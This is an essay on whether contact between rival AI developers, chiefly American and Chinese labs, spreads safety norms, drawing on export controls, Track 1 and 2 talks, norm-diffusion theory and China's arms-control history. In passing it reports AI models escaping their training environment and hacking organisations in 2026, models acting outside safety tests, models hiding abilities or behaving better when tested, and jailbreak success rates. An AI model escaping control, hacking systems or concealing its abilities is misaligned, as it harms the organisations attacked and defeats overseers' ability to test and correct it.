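# Does engagement with rival AI developers spread safety norms?

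## Rival AI developers and the contacts between them

Engagement between rival AI developers means deliberate contact about safety among companies, researchers or governments that compete over artificial intelligence. They share safety research, hold talks, test one another's models or do scientific work together. Many of them hope this will spread safety norms, which are shared expectations about what a responsible developer does to prevent harm, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Critics say such contact changes what rivals say more than what they do, and gives away technology in the process. The debate is most heated over the United States and China, but it applies equally to two companies in San Francisco.

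### The developers and their rivalry

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among three companies: OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI also build their own models.

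China's field is larger and more varied. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai began at Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all maintain model families, and in June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan joined them with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul counts dozens of firms producing competitive models, and they compete with one another as hard as they do with foreign firms. Getting a safety practice adopted across China therefore means persuading many separate companies.

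American frontier developers mostly sell access to their models and keep the parameters, the numbers that training produces, private, while Chinese developers have mostly published theirs. Anyone can download, run, test or alter these open-weight models. This practice may be becoming less common. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China, notes that Chinese developers seem to be keeping their best models proprietary.

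These developers compete for customers, investors and staff, and a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose them to a competitor that does not. If the two countries' developers become evenly matched, Anthropic expects this pressure to grow and both governments to become reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind.

Governments also count on AI developers for economic and military strength. Anthropic reports that China's army already buys commercial models and has used DeepSeek's to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. President Trump expressed the American view on social media in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that in the same month China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons. National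 rivalry makes contact between American and Chinese developers politically delicate in a way that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic does not.

### Where the two countries stand

The United States leads at the end of 2026, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on the index of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, but was ninth by mid-September, after a run of American releases.

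American analysts tend to measure the lead in time. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, told a House committee in April that the best Chinese models trailed by "several months or more". In July, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations put the gap at six to eight months in Froman and McGuire's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. In late November, as Washington tightened its controls, Ahmed (2026) described a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

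These figures conflict less than they seem to. Half a year of progress can amount to a few points on a broad average, and models with similar averages can differ widely in one skill. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It scored 32.2 percent overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. McGuire reads the same assessment as a lag of roughly six months.

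Chinese developers trail American ones by more in resources than in the quality of their models. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic has reasons to stress this shortage, since it competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for tighter controls, but Chan also describes it, along with a shortage of money. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

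### What safety research is

Engineers train a modern AI model on vast amounts of data rather than writing it line by line, and nobody can tell everything it will do by examining it. AI safety research is the attempt to find out what models will do and to control it.

One branch tests for dangerous abilities. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the official page on the July test, shows results on the ExploitBench benchmark, which measures how often a model can build a complete working attack from a given software vulnerability. Researchers run similar tests on knowledge useful for biological or chemical weapons. A developer can use the results to decide whether to release a model, and with what protections.

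Another branch trains models to behave as intended. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes it towards answers that earn better ratings. The method works for whatever the raters want. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that it can teach a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow Communist Party ideology.

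Interpretability researchers try to work out which parts of a model's network produce which behaviour. They hope eventually to provide evidence, beyond good behaviour in testing, that a system is safe for its intended use.

Finally, work on misuse aims to stop people from getting harmful help from a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and users look for phrasings, called jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Anthropic reports that when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried a common jailbreak on a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 model, it complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Open weights make misuse harder to prevent because anyone who downloads the model can remove the safeguards.

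Safety failures in 2026 gave these contacts some urgency. In July a swarm of OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Dylan Welch lists these cases in *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, a German Marshall Fund essay from September 2026, along with later ones in which models from both an American developer (Google's Gemini) and a Chinese one (Moonshot's Kimi K3) acted outside the bounds of their safety tests.

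### What export controls are for

Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and American companies design the best of them. The US government restricts sales to China of these chips and the machines that make them. The official aim is to keep sensitive technology from being used against American national security. In practice, the controls are meant to slow China's progress in frontier AI, including its military uses.

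For some years Chinese developers could partly get round the restrictions by renting American chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to circumvent limits on physical shipments, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls. Data centres that provide "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in China now need a licence for the chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned users.

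Americans disagree about whether to tighten controls further. Anthropic and other advocates of strict controls argue that the United States has limited time to use its advantage in computing power. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, argues that tighter controls would only speed up China's move to its own chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study, estimates that firm enforcement would double the American advantage in 2027, from six times the computing power available to Chinese firms to twelve times. By 2030 the ratio could range from five to seventeen, depending mainly on how fast China's own chip production grows.

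Controls on chips do not stop the spread of ideas or of the text that models produce. In distillation, a developer sends a rival's model hundreds of thousands or even millions of queries and trains its own model on the replies. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this in "malicious campaigns". China called the charge "groundless". Analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) say that distillation is not the only explanation for China's progress and point to more efficient methods. Distillation requires no dialogue, joint paper or meeting, so some capability would still pass between rivals if all engagement stopped.

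### Forms of engagement

The loosest form of contact is publication. In December 2022 Anthropic published a paper on constitutional AI, a technique in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. Because the paper was public, DeepSeek could use the approach without talking to Anthropic, and two years later it named constitutional AI among the methods it had used to train its V3 model.

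Joint authorship puts researchers at rival developers in direct contact. In 2017 staff of OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, which were already competitors, wrote a paper on teaching AI systems from human judgements of their behaviour. The method was an early version of the training on human ratings that most developers now use. Co-authors may also pass on tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody can fully write down.

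Expert dialogues, which diplomats call Track 2 talks, bring together people who do not speak for their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in 2023, gather Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" for AI, one of which was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

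Track 1 talks are official talks between governments. The current example is the US–China AI dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced it in September 2026, along with an American proposal that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

Developers can also make shared commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. These policies state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

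Developers also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published what they found. Through such a test, a company learns about its competitor's weaknesses, and the competitor learns how the company tests.

### The case for contact and the case against

Supporters of engagement point out that an AI accident can spread beyond the country where it begins, so a rival's safety is partly one's own. RAND compares the situation with the Cold War, when the United States shared the technology for permissive action links (locks against unauthorised nuclear launches) with the Soviet Union. It suggests that Washington may again want "to keep its competitors safer to assure its own safety". Welch expects little from the 2026 talks, but wants the two governments to build channels now because they will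 need them once the dangers become harder to ignore. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that an alert system would not require mutual trust at first, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable.

Some people favour talks with China mainly for what the United States can learn from them. Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" (quoted in Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The United States would still gain this visibility even if no Chinese developer changed its practices.

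One argument against working with rivals on safety is that much of this work can also make a model more capable. RAND warns that collaborating with China, even on safety, could strengthen China's competitive position and give it capabilities to use later against the United States and its allies. Owners may also use a system more boldly if it is safer. RAND's analysts concede that skilled Chinese researchers would eventually discover most of the same things, but argue that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress becomes much faster. They prefer contact on less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting, and think the United States could learn from China about incident reporting.

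Other critics doubt the rival's good faith. In October 2023 Liz Truss, the former British prime minister, urged Rishi Sunak to withdraw China's invitation to the first AI Safety Summit. She argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and that nobody could expect it to abide by the summit's agreements. On this view, inviting a government makes it look like a responsible power without securing commitments it can be trusted to keep. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, is milder. He thinks the two countries could easily set up an alert system, but he told Lim and Kok that "little will change" when it comes to reducing the competition itself.

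Many people support both engaging with Chinese developers and restricting them. Anthropic supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts but also wants to deny Chinese developers chips, arguing that engagement works best when the United States has a large lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, says officials in Beijing see the American wish to widen the gap as the main problem between the two countries. China therefore objects most to the lead that Anthropic thinks would make talks productive, though Chen still expects room for cooperation on certain common interests.

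## What it means for a safety norm to spread

People who argue about engagement often count different things as success, such as a signed pledge, a new testing team or a postponed launch. Each might be a sign that a safety norm has reached a rival, but these steps differ greatly in how much the rival gives up and how much they improve safety. The rival might also have taken any of them without engagement.

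### Norms, laws, techniques and habits

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states, doctors or AI developers. They say norms differ from other rules in their "oughtness", meaning that members of the group believe a proper member follows the norm and think less of one who does not.

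Nobody can directly observe whether people believe they ought to follow a norm, but those who break one tend to explain themselves. When the United States kept using land mines in South Korea, it explained why it had to. Finnemore and Sikkink take this as evidence that American officials recognised a norm against mines, since otherwise they would have had nothing to justify. By the same reasoning, a developer that skips the usual safety tests and publishes an excuse has acknowledged a norm. If it skips them silently and none of its peers complain, the norm probably doesn't exist.

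A law is a rule that a state enforces. Laws and norms often overlap, but a developer may obey a testing law only to avoid the fine and would stop testing if the legislature repealed it.

People can use a technique for purposes its inventors did not intend. According to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), American and Chinese developers both value testing, but Chinese tests focus less on abilities that matter for national security and more on controlling politically sensitive content. A Chinese developer could therefore learn an American testing method and use it mainly to improve censorship.

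Habits are hard to tell from norms. Engineers may run a test before every release simply because it has always been on the checklist. A long-established norm looks much the same, because people no longer discuss it. But when someone drops the test to save a week, colleagues object only if running it was a norm.

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle for norms among states. It begins when a few committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade others. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. If enough states accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point, after which others follow quickly, partly through imitation and concern for status. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty countries, and about forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years. In the last stage, people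 take the norm for granted.

Many norms never reach a tipping point, and those that do rarely reach it before a third of states have joined. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that scholars have no theory to explain why. That figure may mean little for frontier developers, since a third of them is only a handful of companies. Finnemore and Sikkink's point about who joins applies better to developers. Just as a ban on land mines needs the countries that make and use them, a norm of testing for dangerous abilities needs the developers whose models might have them.

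### Four levels of adoption

A developer can adopt a norm at four levels. Suppose the norm is to test each new model for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. The developer can say publicly that it will run the test. It can write the test into its procedures, naming who runs it and what result would stop a release. It can actually run the test on each model. And it can follow the norm when doing so is costly, by holding back a profitable model that fails.

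The most informative cases are those where following a safety norm hurts the developer's business, because a developer has many reasons to run an easy test, including good publicity. These cases are also rare. A developer whose models have never failed a safety test has had no occasion to delay a release, so the lack of a delay is not evidence of bad faith.

Sociologists call a gap between formal rules and daily work "decoupling". Meyer and Rowan introduced the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), arguing that many organisations adopt rules because outsiders expect them to. Having the rules brings legitimacy and money, but following them closely would often get in the way of the work. Managers therefore keep the rules and the work apart by leaving the work to professionals, setting vague goals and inspecting as little as possible. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals try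 to ignore information about how many patients they cure.

Organisations in an industry can look alike on paper while working quite differently. This matters for AI because outsiders mostly see documents. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) notes that AI ethics principles from different countries and institutions already agree to a surprising degree. That agreement reveals little about what companies do. Outside AI, *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi, 2012) describes research showing that countries that trade heavily with partners that protect workers' rights tend to strengthen their own protections. The effect is larger on their laws than on how they carry them out.

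Decoupling can happen without any intent to deceive. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the centre, decoupling was sometimes intended and sometimes unplanned.

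Something similar happens in technology companies. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at such firms. Product teams were generally friendly and said they wanted to help. Yet proposals that might have delayed a launch risked being dropped, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on. The sample is small, and many people declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Still, the interviews suggest that a norm can have plenty of goodwill and fail when following it would require a sacrifice, such as a delayed launch.

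Another kind of gap arises when staff follow a rule faithfully but the rule does not achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, consider this gap more common and more consequential. A developer might run every test in its policy and still miss the ability that later causes harm. They expect this gap where outcomes are hard to measure, as in AI safety, where success is often the absence of an accident.

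Outsiders can check statements and published procedures far more easily than practice. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to assess the 16 companies that had signed the commitments, which were first agreed in 2023. They turned eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. On protecting model weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy a model), the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. But a zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, so a company that guards its weights well but reasonably keeps its methods private gets the same score as one that leaves them exposed.

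### Whether contact was the cause

A developer may have its own reasons for following a norm, even one that requires large sacrifices. Shalizi and Thomas illustrate the problem in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2010) with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. They may instead have become friends because both love thrills, and each would have jumped alone. Or they may both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when jumping is safer than staying on the bridge as it collapses.

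Rival developers can adopt the same safety norm without influencing one another. They may all sell in a country whose law requires a certain test, or an accident such as the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 may alarm them all. Banks and hospitals may demand the same assurances from every supplier, and engineers who trained in the same university departments may bring the same ideas to different employers.

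Prior similarity is harder to deal with, because developers that already care about safety are more likely to attend safety meetings. Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Many of them presumably sought out that work because the subject already interested them. Shalizi and Thomas prove that when unobserved traits affect both who is in contact and how they behave, observation cannot separate influence from similarity without strong further assumptions. A researcher would have to know the relevant traits, such as what a company's leaders thought about testing before the first meeting.

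Developers can also learn the same lesson separately. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* compares a model in which governments learn from each other's experiments with one in which each learns only from its own. The two models produce such similar results that much of the accepted evidence for the spread of policies could have come from governments acting independently. For this reason, Elkins and Simmons (2005), in *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion*, use "diffusion" only for a process in which one party's choices affect another's, and not for similar outcomes alone.

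Five kinds of evidence help to tell these explanations apart.

Timing is more useful for ruling out influence than for proving it. If a rival was already running a test before a meeting, the meeting did not cause it to start. If the rival started the test afterwards, that is much weaker evidence that the meeting was the cause. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody, yet people's earlier behaviour still predicted what their friends did later, because the friends were alike.

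Copied wording can be close to conclusive evidence of influence, especially when it includes mistakes. Gilardi recounts how Venezuela took its blacklist of tax havens from Mexican legislation. The Venezuelan text referred to the Mexican constitution and blacklisted Venezuela itself, because Venezuela was on Mexico's list. A common cause would not produce these mistakes. However, copied text shows influence only on the document, and anyone can copy a published safety policy without speaking to the developer that wrote it.

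Testimony from the people involved can show how an idea raised in a meeting came to influence a decision, but it is open to bias. Organisers like to claim credit for their dialogues, while a Chinese company might not want to admit that it learned from an American one (or might say that it did out of politeness). Internal notes from the time deserve more weight than interviews given after the dialogue's funding has come up for renewal.

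Researchers can also compare developers with more and less contact. In the White House study, the six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers share safety information. Contact may have raised their scores, but they are also some of the largest companies in the field, with the most staff to write public documents. All six were among the first seven companies to sign, in July 2023, which suggests they were keener from the start. A fairer comparison would use a similar developer that missed the contact for an unrelated reason, such as a refused visa.

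Finally, contact sometimes stops, which can show whether it was helping. If a government bans the talks and the rival then adopts fewer new safety practices than comparable developers do, the talks were probably helping. If the rival merely keeps its old practices, that proves little, since a norm that people take for granted should survive without meetings. A rival that leaves the talks because it has lost interest in safety would have adopted fewer new practices anyway, so its decline is not good evidence that the talks had helped.

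### Three hypothetical rivals

A developer might sign a pledge at an international summit to test whether its models can help with biological weapons, then hire no testers, set no budget and release its next model on schedule. That developer has adopted the norm only in public statements. Contact may well have led it to sign, but nobody is safer yet. Critics can hold the company to its pledge, but the pledge can also do harm because, as Wang and colleagues warn, a public commitment can create the illusion that a company is acting.

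Suppose a developer starts testing its models for hacking ability a month after a joint workshop with a competitor. The tests are real, and staff run them on every model. But the developer's budget shows that managers approved the tests three months before the workshop. Anyone who compared the company before and after the workshop would credit the workshop with a change that was already planned. If the tests started in March but would have started in June without the workshop, the workshop deserves credit only for the three-month difference.

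In the last case, an engineer learns from a competitor how to test whether a model hides its abilities from its developers. Back at work, she runs the test on a model that is nearly ready for sale. The model fails, and the company delays a profitable release by six weeks to fix it. The company has adopted the norm at a financial cost, and her notes from the meeting are good evidence that contact was the cause, because they describe the same unusual test settings that the competitor uses.

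Whether a norm has spread is less certain. If managers say that any responsible developer would have waited, and criticise developers that don't, they have adopted the norm. If they waited only because they feared a lawsuit, they have learned a technique without adopting the norm, though the delay protects customers just as well. It is also unclear what else the engineer learned at the meeting, and whether the company will trust its next model with more dangerous work because it passed the test.

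### The six premises

The claim that engagement makes a rival safer on balance rests on six premises, any of which could be false for a particular form of contact.

1. Contact reaches people who can decide (reach). They need not attend in person, as long as what happens there gets to them. The premise fails if the participants have no influence over training and release decisions and no access to anyone who does.

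2. The practice can be passed on (transferability). It fails if the rival's engineers make an honest attempt and cannot get the practice to work, perhaps because it depends on tacit knowledge, on secrets the other side will not share or on computing power they lack.

3. The rival adopts the practice because of the contact (cause). Dated plans from before the contact would refute this. So would similar developers that had no contact and adopted the practice just as quickly.

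4. The practice governs costly decisions (conduct). The evidence against it would be a rival that runs the test when it is convenient, then skips it or ignores the result when a launch is at stake.

5. The capability passed on does not outweigh the gain in safety (capability cost). What counts is the capability the rival would not have obtained anyway from published papers, distillation or its own research. The premise fails if that extra capability creates more danger than the safety practice removes.

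6. The rival does not spend the added safety on greater risks (risk-taking). Suppose a safeguard halves the chance of an accident each time a company puts a model to some hazardous use. If the company responds by tripling that use, the expected number of accidents rises by half. The premise fails when the extra risk cancels the protection, which in this example happens once use has doubled.

Contact produces a safety gain only if reach, transferability, cause and conduct all hold. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, all four would hold only about 41 percent of the time. In reality they are connected, since a meeting that includes a chief executive makes both cause and conduct more likely. Capability transfer and risk-taking are matters of degree, so contact that passes along some capability can still be worthwhile if the safety gain is large enough.

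## How contact could change a rival's conduct

A meeting between rivals affects a safety practice only if someone leaves with a reason to act differently and can persuade colleagues who were not there. Political scientists have identified several such reasons. Each motivates different people and leaves different evidence, so knowing which one applied helps in judging whether contact caused a change and whether the change will last once it requires sacrifices.

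### Why a rival might change

Contact could change a rival's conduct by changing what its staff believe. Suppose one company's researchers show a rival's head of model training that some models behave better when they recognise a test. If the evidence convinces her, she will want more realistic tests whether or not anyone outside her company hears about them. If persuasion caused the change, we would expect her to make the argument in her own words in internal notes, and the new tests to continue after the meetings stop.

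Executives who want to look responsible may adopt a practice without being persuaded of its merits, because people they respect praise it or criticise companies that lack it. Adoption then depends more on who is watching than on the arguments for the practice, so it is likely to come shortly before a summit, in work that outsiders can see, and to weaken when attention moves elsewhere.

New companies often imitate established ones. Staff drafting a company's first safety policy may have no settled view of what belongs in it, so they tend to copy headings and thresholds from established companies' policies, including some that make little sense for their own products.

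Engineers can also learn from a competitor's results. If a rival reports that outside testers found a serious flaw its in-house review had missed, a company may hire outside testers and drop its own in-house review. A company that was only imitating the rival would copy both practices. One that is learning from the results will usually repeat the experiment on its own models before changing its practices, which leaves dated records. A published report can teach the same lesson as a meeting, unless the important details are hard to put in writing.

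Competition gives a developer's sales managers and recruiters a reason to support safety practices. The developer may lose a bank's contract because another supplier could provide test results, or find that safety researchers prefer to work elsewhere. The new practice will probably appear first in the products that demanding customers buy. This can happen without any contact between the two developers, so engagement contributed only if it produced the standard that customers ask for.

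### Changing an organisation and changing a person

Contact can lead an organisation's leaders to change its conduct soon afterwards. It can also influence someone who only gains power later. For example, an engineer may return from a workshop convinced that a safety test matters, fail to persuade colleagues for five years, and then become head of research. An evaluation one year after the workshop would miss this effect.

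This slower influence is harder to verify. A researcher can follow the careers of people who attended workshops and compare their decisions in office with those of others in similar jobs. But leaders who already want safer practices will tend to promote people who favour those practices, and such people are also the most likely to have attended. Any difference in their decisions may therefore not be due to the workshops.

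### China in international security institutions

The most detailed test of these ideas on a rival government is Alastair Iain Johnston's *Social States* (2007), which examines China's dealings with four security institutions between 1980 and 2000. Johnston chose a hard case, because Chinese officials had inherited a strong belief in power politics from the Mao era and arms control required them to accept limits on weapons. He wanted to know why they accepted limits that did not make China stronger relative to other states.

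Johnston distinguishes three processes. In mimicking, a newcomer who does not yet know the rules cautiously copies other members. In social influence, members respond to others' approval and disapproval because they want status. In persuasion, people adopt new beliefs about cause and effect or about what is right. According to Ambrosetti's (2010) review of Johnston's book, he conducted more than 120 interviews, mostly with Chinese officials and experts but also with North American, Japanese and Singaporean practitioners.

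Johnston tries to rule out material interest by looking for payments or threats that might have secured China's cooperation, and for any gain in relative power. Where he finds neither, he treats a social explanation as more likely. This reasoning depends on his having thought of every material motive, and on interviews that nobody else can check. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, points out that the interviews were all anonymous and date from 1996 to 2001. Johnston admits that the secrecy of Chinese security policy makes this kind of research difficult.

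#### The Conference on Disarmament

China joined this UN negotiating body in Geneva in 1980. Johnston attributes the early changes in its conduct to mimicking. Chinese diplomats copied other delegations' working papers and procedures, and replaced political speeches with technical argument. The Foreign Ministry needed specialists to keep up. As the talks grew faster and more complex, those specialists came to lead coordination among Chinese ministries, despite rivalry with the army and the nuclear weapons industry. Many officials' careers now depended on China staying in the talks. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000) reports that the ministry gave arms control its own department in 1997.

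This is good evidence that contact can lead a rival to create offices and routines, and so to adopt norms at the level of written procedures. The copied offices and routines also produced a group inside the government with reasons to argue for restraint, whether or not anyone intended it.

#### The test-ban treaty

The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions is a better case for judging whether a rival will change its conduct when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. The United States had carried out more than a thousand tests by the 1990s and China fewer than fifty, so a ban would preserve China's disadvantage. Negotiations ran from January 1994 to August 1996. China kept testing once or twice a year during that period, then signed the treaty on the day it opened, 24 September 1996, according to Johnson's *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice* (2013).

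Johnston attributes China's decision to sign the nuclear test ban treaty to social influence. The army and the weapons scientists stood to lose from the treaty, while Chinese diplomats looked for compromises that would protect the country's image as a responsible great power. Criticism from non-Western states seems to have hurt most, because China had long presented itself as their friend. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the Chinese test site, lodged formal protests. When Beijing announced a halt to testing in July 1996, it described the decision as partly a response to appeals from states without nuclear weapons.

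China also faced material pressure. Japan suspended its grant aid after China's test of May 1995, and Gill and Medeiros report that some analysts thought China cancelled a test that autumn to avoid losing more. After China stopped testing and signed, the two governments began negotiating a loan package worth about $5.3 billion. But Japan never withheld its loans, which made up most of the aid, and China went on testing in 1996. The aid probably mattered somewhat, but it is hard to believe that it alone decided the question.

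Ambrosetti objects to Johnston's division between social and material motives. He argues that officials with a good reputation abroad can win resources at home, so concern for standing may be a material interest too. He also thinks that powerful states help to create what looks like spontaneous collective disapproval. If he is right, listing payments and threats could not isolate a purely social effect.

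*Coercive Engagement* (Wei 2020) offers an alternative to socialisation. It argues that the United States and its allies held Chinese leaders to their own public statements, a process called rhetorical entrapment. The slogans Wei cites, "peaceful rise" and "peaceful development", became prominent only in the 2000s, but China had been calling for disarmament for decades, so the argument does not depend on them. Entrapment requires an earlier public promise and someone willing to quote it. Even an insincere safety pledge would therefore have some value, although a developer held to one pledge may make the next one vaguer.

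China signed the test ban two months after its last declared test, so it may have waited until its weapons scientists had most of the data they needed. Johnson wrote in 2013 that no signatory had tested since signing. But in 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* contrasted China's declared support for the ban with reported testing at Lop Nur, which China denies. If the reports are accurate, China made some sacrifice to follow the norm in the 1990s but now only declares support for it.

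#### Landmines and conventional weapons

In 1996 China also accepted a revised protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which set standards to make anti-personnel mines less dangerous to civilians. The army again bore the cost, since it earned money from selling mines. Johnston explains this case the same way as the test ban.

He also examines China's refusal to sign the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, and its resistance to criticism of its human rights record. Disapproval therefore changed Beijing's conduct only under some conditions. Ambrosetti finds this part of the book especially useful and suggests that the Ottawa campaign had less effect on China partly because it took place outside the usual talks between governments, with activist groups applying much of the pressure. The United States and Russia also stayed out of the convention, so refusing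 to sign did not isolate China among the great powers the way nuclear testing had in 1996.

#### The ASEAN Regional Forum

Johnston's most ambitious claim is about the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Southeast Asian states and their partners have discussed security since 1994. He argues that taking part persuaded some Chinese officials that states in the region could become safer by working together instead of each relying only on itself. Ambrosetti finds the evidence thin because it relies on official statements and media coverage, which are poor guides to private belief. Johnston also struggles to rule out that China's leaders simply wanted a counterweight to American pressure.

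Documents from the period fit both accounts. In August 1995 the forum encouraged its members to publish statements of defence policy, and about three months later China issued its first white paper on arms control. Gill and Medeiros found that it mostly repeated positions already available elsewhere. A fuller paper followed in 1998, scheduled to be ready for that year's forum meeting. But in the same period China stopped reporting its arms trade to a UN register, in protest at American entries on sales to Taiwan.

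People who act strategically may still have sincerely changed their minds. Johnston (2005), in *Conclusions and Extensions*, suggests that sincere converts may even act more strategically, because they want the new policy to succeed. A diplomat who tells his generals that a forum will weaken American influence might believe it, or he might have chosen the argument most likely to persuade them. Researchers could tell which only from private records, and few are available.

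Rosemary Foot, another reviewer, stresses that the book is about individuals and groups who work in institutions and then try to influence policy, and that it allows for people conforming without changing their beliefs. The focus on individuals and groups makes its findings easier to apply to companies, which also send small delegations to meetings and argue afterwards about what to do. It also means that delegates who sincerely accept a safety norm must still persuade their company to act on it.

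#### A comparison with payments and threats

Material incentives won a specific concession from China over its arms trade with Iran in the same decade. Gill and Medeiros judge that American pressure worked best on nuclear exports. China limited, and perhaps ended, its nuclear assistance to Iran in return for Washington's offer to activate a dormant agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation. Chinese firms kept to the letter of their commitments on missiles but sold production equipment that the rules did not clearly cover. The nuclear concession came quickly, but nothing suggests that the officials or firms involved came to think the sales were wrong.

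### Experts who share a theory

Peter Haas's account of persuasion relies on experts more than diplomats. *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy they want to advance. Governments turn to them when a problem is new or technical and officials cannot tell where their own interests lie. The scientists who advise governments on climate are the best-known example.

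Such experts gain lasting influence by taking government posts. In an earlier study of efforts to clean up the Mediterranean, Haas found that governments supported stronger controls where marine scientists and their allies had established themselves in the administration. The difficulty about promotion applies here too, since a government that hires ecologists may already be inclined to listen to them.

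Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). In the late 1950s and early 1960s, American strategists and scientists developed a theory of arms control. They argued that missile defences could make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences and might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. Some of them joined the Kennedy administration. Their ideas also reached Soviet scientists, partly through the Pugwash conferences, an unofficial forum that later helped spread locks for nuclear weapons.

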